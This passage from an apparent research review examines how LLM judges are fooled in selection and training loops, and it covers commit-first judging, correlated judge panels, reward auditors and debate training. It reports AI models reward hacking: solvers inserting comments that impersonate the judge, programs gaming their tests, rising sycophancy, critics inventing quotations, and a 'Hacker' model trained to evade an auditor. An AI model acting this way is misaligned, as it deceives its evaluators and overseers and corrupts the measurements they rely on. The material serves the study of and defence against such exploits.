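| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 |
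| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must agree | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 |
| Qwen3-4B, solving each problem without seeing the answer | 1.2% → 1.0% | 96 → 96 |

The panel's 55 percent is the mildest of three runs, which averaged 65 percent.

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself did little good when it could see the candidate's answer, and it still passed 71.9 percent of wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, which was still visible, and false passes fell to 1.2 percent.

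Committing first works because persuasive reasoning can no longer affect the verdict. A wrong answer passes only if the judge has made the same mistake. If the judge solves a share a of the problems that candidates get wrong, then

false-pass rate ≤ 1 − a

Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of the problems, so the limit was 7 percent. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to a mathematics problem are often different. The 71.9 percent under the other instruction was ten times the limit, which means the judge was copying the candidate's solutions when it was supposed to solve the problems independently.

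The test conditions favoured the remedy, because the judge could reason and the writer couldn't. In a culling loop, candidates may fail mainly on problems that are also hard for the judge. Suppose they fail only on the hardest tenth of problems, and the judge solves 30 percent of that tenth and all of the other problems. It still solves 93 percent overall, but the limit on false passes is now 70 percent.

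The judge also needs an answer to compare with the model's, which it has for a sum but not for a market report. Blocking false passes doesn't by itself teach a model anything. When Zhou used the judge's independent solutions as the training reward, none of about 380 wrong answers passed, but the model's accuracy hardly changed.

### When the judge can't do the task

Zhou tested best-of-n selection by having judges pick from 16 programs per programming problem, then measured how far the pass rate of the chosen programs exceeded their real success rate. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a weaker judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

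*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the remedy in a loop much closer to culling. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs a round for twelve rounds, with the two best serving as examples for the next eight. Half of each program's score came from tests visible within the loop, and half came from Claude Opus 4.8, using a standard judging template from DeepEval, a popular evaluation package. Hidden tests measured whether the programs really worked.

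One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged 1–2 with 3–4, although those ranges don't touch. The judge identified the line that caused this, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to commit to its own program first, no faulty program scored 0.8 or more, and both runs ended with correct programs.

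On a second task, reading durations written as text, the judge's own program was wrong. Having the judge commit to that program first raised the number of highly scored faulty programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. One run ended with programs that did exactly as well on the hidden tests as the judge's flawed program, while the judge's score was 0.99.

Gozel proposes a quick way to predict where committing first is safe. The judge attempts the task, and its attempts are run through hidden tests. Opus solved the ranges task once in three tries and never solved the durations task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the ranges task all three times. When it judged that task without committing first, only 4 of the run's 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The idea is sensible, but three tries are too few to predict much. Opus's success as a judge on the ranges task may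 also have involved luck, since a judge that solves a task a third of the time will often commit to a wrong answer.

This experiment doesn't measure how fast an exploit spreads. The gap between score and correctness opened in the first round, so Sonnet already tended to write the faulty program. Without a run that picks survivors at random, it's hard to say how much selection added.

Popular software hasn't adopted the remedy. Gozel examined 24 default judges from eight evaluation frameworks, and none commits first. Nine are instead instructed to reason step by step with the candidate's answer in view, which is close to the instruction that left the false-pass rate in Zhou's test at 71.9 percent.

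### Why panels of judges share mistakes

A panel should help if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each pass 20 percent of wrong answers, and an answer needs all three votes. If their mistakes are independent, the panel passes

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 percent of wrong answers. Now suppose that a fifth of the wrong answers are plausible enough to pass each judge 80 percent of the time, and that the rest pass each judge 5 percent of the time. Each judge still passes 20 percent overall, but the panel passes

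0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.103

or about 13 times as many. Selection then makes the plausible answers more common. Once all the wrong answers are plausible, the panel passes 51 percent of them, and even a panel of nine such judges would pass 13 percent.

Zhou's results fit this pattern. If the three judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have passed 24 percent of wrong answers before training and 47 percent after it. It actually passed 44 and 55 percent. By the end, the main problem was that training had raised all three judges' error rates together. The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it passed from 41 to 73 percent, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges.

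Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation φ between judges was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. Some of these errors are debatable because people often disagree about such sentences too, but Kohli found almost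 the same number of effective votes when the models compared chatbot answers.

Changing the members didn't easily fix this in other studies either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the middle verdict of three language models repeated 82 of 83 errors that a specialised judge had made confidently. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), taking five votes from a small Qwen judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

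Panels can still be useful when nobody is optimizing against them. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling product data, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every member. Errors were more correlated within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

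### Making a good score cheaper to earn than to fake

Verification is the counterpart of honest signalling, because a check can give good work an advantage that bad work can't easily match. The last column of Zhou's results table shows this advantage. Under the ordinary Qwen3-4B judge, a right answer was eventually only 6 points more likely to pass than a wrong one, so selection favoured right answers only weakly. When the same model solved the problems itself, the advantage was 96 points.

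A check must distinguish good work from the particular bad work that competes with it. Gozel's visible tests were a form of verification, but the correct and faulty programs both passed all of them. The correct program was no harder to write, since the fault was an unnecessary "+ 1", but it earned no extra marks. The hidden tests used random inputs, and the first one exposed the fault. A loop could include random tests in its score, though it would then need a new hidden set to measure real quality.

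Checking every report can take a lot of work, but checking a sample may be enough to deter forgery. In the earlier example of invented sources, forging stopped being an advantage once the judge penalised more than about 28 percent of forgeries. Looking up the sources in a third of the reports would be enough if the check caught every forgery in them. If it caught only 80 percent of those forgeries, the overall rate would be 27 percent, which is slightly too low.

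Approved work deserves more checking than rejected work, because false passes survive and multiply. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to panels that judge factual claims. It estimates how often the judges accept the same corrupted claims, then checks the riskiest approvals against evidence. The equivalent in a culling loop would be to check the ten survivors before copying them.

Checks fail when candidates find an easier trick that the check doesn't cover. A reward for well-supported sentences led Pham and colleagues' model to copy its sources. Mechanical rules like Wahi's make only the tricks they describe harder to use.

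### Replacing the judge

Replacing a judge removes exploits only if the new judge doesn't share the weaknesses they depend on. In Zhou's experiment, replacing Qwen3-4B with Llama after training would have cut false passes from 91 to 57 percent, while replacing it with Gemma would have left them almost unchanged at 92 percent.

A newer or larger model isn't reliably a better judge. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of the Chinese model MiniMax on four sets of judgments. Of 18 steps from one version to the next, only two brought a clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen to the second smallest. The strongest MiniMax judges were less biased than the smallest Qwen, but the latest one still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

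Replacing the judge also makes it harder to compare scores over time. If the average mark for market reports rises from 6 to 7 when the judge changes, the reports may be better, or the new judge may give higher marks for the same work. Having the new judge mark a saved sample of old reports would help to tell which. If it gives them an average of 6.8, most of the rise came from the judge. Even a minor update can disrupt scoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which compares adjacent versions of the same models, reports a collapse in scoring that left the judge's written reasons intact.

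Comparability between scores from different judges matters a great deal for an optimizer that compares each new prompt with the stored score of the current best. A generous old score could keep a bad prompt in place indefinitely, especially if the new judge is stricter. Comparability matters less for culling, provided that one judge scores all the agents in a given round.

### Retraining the judge and training an auditor

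Retraining gives the judge new information about the candidates it now scores. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) alternated between training a small language model and retraining the reward model that scored it. Each time, a much larger reward model labelled new answers in place of people. Over four rounds, exploitation generally decreased but didn't disappear, and the gains diminished after the third round.

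Keeping the labels from every round worked much better than keeping only the latest. Restarting the language model from its original version each time was safer than continuing from the last version, which often failed to unlearn earlier exploits. All of this depended on new labels from outside the loop. The larger model was also the final measure of quality, so the experiment couldn't detect mistakes that the larger model shared with the models it was teaching.

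Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, left the reward model alone and trained a separate detector. A model called the Hacker learned to earn high rewards without triggering an Auditor, which learned to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal state. The researchers updated the Auditor whenever the Hacker was getting past it, and continued to train it on older exploits that it still missed. They then froze it and used it to reduce suspicious rewards in ordinary training:

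adjusted reward = R × A^γ

Here R is the original reward, A is the Auditor's estimate of the chance that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how strongly the Auditor's doubt reduces the reward. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including those for a reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
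| Giving in to a user who is wrong | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Programs that game their tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |

Beigi and colleagues explain the Auditor's lead by saying that a model can eventually find a way around a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor guards against exploits continuously. But they also froze the Auditor during this stage, so a model could in principle find a way around it too. The Auditor's access to the reward model's internal state seems a better explanation. Among answers with high rewards, the average reward was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploitative ones, but the Auditor's average scores were 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploitative ones.

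The Auditor detected unfamiliar exploits only if they resembled those it had been trained on. Training on flattery helped it detect padding, and vice versa. When it was trained on either of these and tested on programs that game their tests, or the reverse, its discrimination was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A company that uses its judge through an online service usually can't read the judge's internal state.

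### Scores that evolve with the skills

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang and colleagues evolved a scoring method made of small detectors, each looking for one kind of defect. The loop favoured combinations of detectors that agreed with ten reference examples, and separate examples that the loop never used served as a check. On programming, database queries and report writing, the skills improved 88 to 110 percent as much as they did when the same loop used correct answers or the best available rubric.

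Without the safeguards that tied it to its reference examples, the scoring method no longer measured quality. Even with them, the evolved skills exploited the rubric for reports. An independent judge detected this, and adding a single detector stopped it. A judge with knowledge of the task then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77 percent of pairs, excluding ties.

Ten examples can stop a scoring method from becoming meaningless, but they can't cover every exploit. A feature found in 5 percent of good or bad work will be missing from ten randomly chosen examples about 60 percent of the time. The evidence that reports improved relies on a model judge, so it's weaker than the evidence from programming and database queries.

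### A fixed judge with a critic that learns

Debate training leaves the judge fixed and changes what it reads. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model based on Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution with its criticism and voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the solution was correct, and the critic's was the remaining share.

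Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, and accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic, accuracy did not fall, and the judge still distinguished right solutions from wrong ones about as well as before.

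Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the reward came from correct answers, so debate recovered 45 percent of the gap between the last two. Exploitation may have come later with debate partly because training was slower. The researchers used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted half of each batch to the critic. Slower training would delay exploitation even if the criticism were useless, but it doesn't so easily explain the higher peak.

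The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote long criticisms and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words mostly prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. Giving the solver a second turn to reply helped that judge but made no difference to the stronger one.

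Results elsewhere are mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that debate may not help when the judge is a weaker AI model. Mathematics also has definite answers that a critic can appeal to, which market reports often lack.

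### Evolving against a growing set of opponents

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a changing standard in Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors try to crash one another in a simulated computer. A language model rewrote the warriors, and the simulation determined which survived.

They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie 96.3 percent of the opponents, but the average warrior could do so against only 27.9 percent. Each had specialized in beating the opponent it evolved against.

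They then evolved warriors in rounds, with each new one facing the winners of earlier rounds. Over 96 runs, the warriors gradually did better against human-written opponents they had never faced. Facing up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest one led to 77 percent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their code remained different.

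This suggests that a loop should keep its old judges and exploits after each update, as Wolf and colleagues found with old labels. But a win in Core War is decided objectively, by which program is still running, so a warrior that beats ten opponents has a real ability. A report may satisfy ten judges only because they share a mistake. Adding opponents should improve agents only if beating them requires good work.

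### Resistance, an endless chase or runaway

An update makes a judge resistant to an exploit when it gives the judge information that the exploit can't fake. The outside labels in Wolf and colleagues' experiment provided such information, as did the detector that closed the loophole in the report rubric. Unlike the females in chase-away selection, a judge won't develop resistance by itself, so someone who notices the damage has to supply the labels.

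New exploits will probably keep appearing if each update to the judge fixes only the latest one and others remain easy to find. The image classifiers for handwritten digits, for example, were still easy to fool after fourteen rounds of retraining. A long memory of past exploits stops them from coming back, but it can't prevent new ones.

Runaway happens only if the judge's preference moves in the same direction as the candidates, and further. Suppose a judge's favourite report has 100 more words of padding than the average report, and agents close half the gap each round. After each round, the amount of padding the judge prefers changes by k words for every word the agents added in that round. The table shows the result after ten rounds.

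| k | What the judge does | Padding added after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Retreats as padding grows | 67 words |
| 0 | Stays fixed | 100 words |
| 0.5 | Follows at half the pace | 189 words |
| 1 | Keeps the gap constant | 500 words |
| 1.5 | Moves further than the agents | 1,663 words |

Only the last row describes a runaway process, in which each round adds more than the one before. None of the experiments here measured k, so it is still a conjecture that retraining on past winners could raise k above 1. The conjecture is most plausible for a judge trained to tell winners from losers, especially if its own earlier verdicts serve as the correct labels.

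Related systems give reasons to test it. *DecoEvo* warns that if a loop picks new rubrics by the current agent's score, apparent progress can come from a rubric that is easier to satisfy. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a rubric writer that learns without human labels, from pairs of answers that all come from the model it helps to train. *DUET* (2026) improves an agent and its grader in turn and limits the size of each update, which should slow any drift but wouldn't reverse it.

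The closest measured failure to runaway comes from *Who Grades the Grader?*, whose scoring method stopped measuring quality when it ran without its safeguards. A runaway judge would instead reward ever more of some trait. A team could tell the two failures apart by saving every version of the judge and having each one score the winners from every round, along with a fixed set of reports of known quality. A judge that had stopped measuring quality would give good and bad reports similar scores. A runaway judge would still score reports differently according to the exaggerated trait, but each version would give its highest scores to a more extreme amount of it than the last version did.
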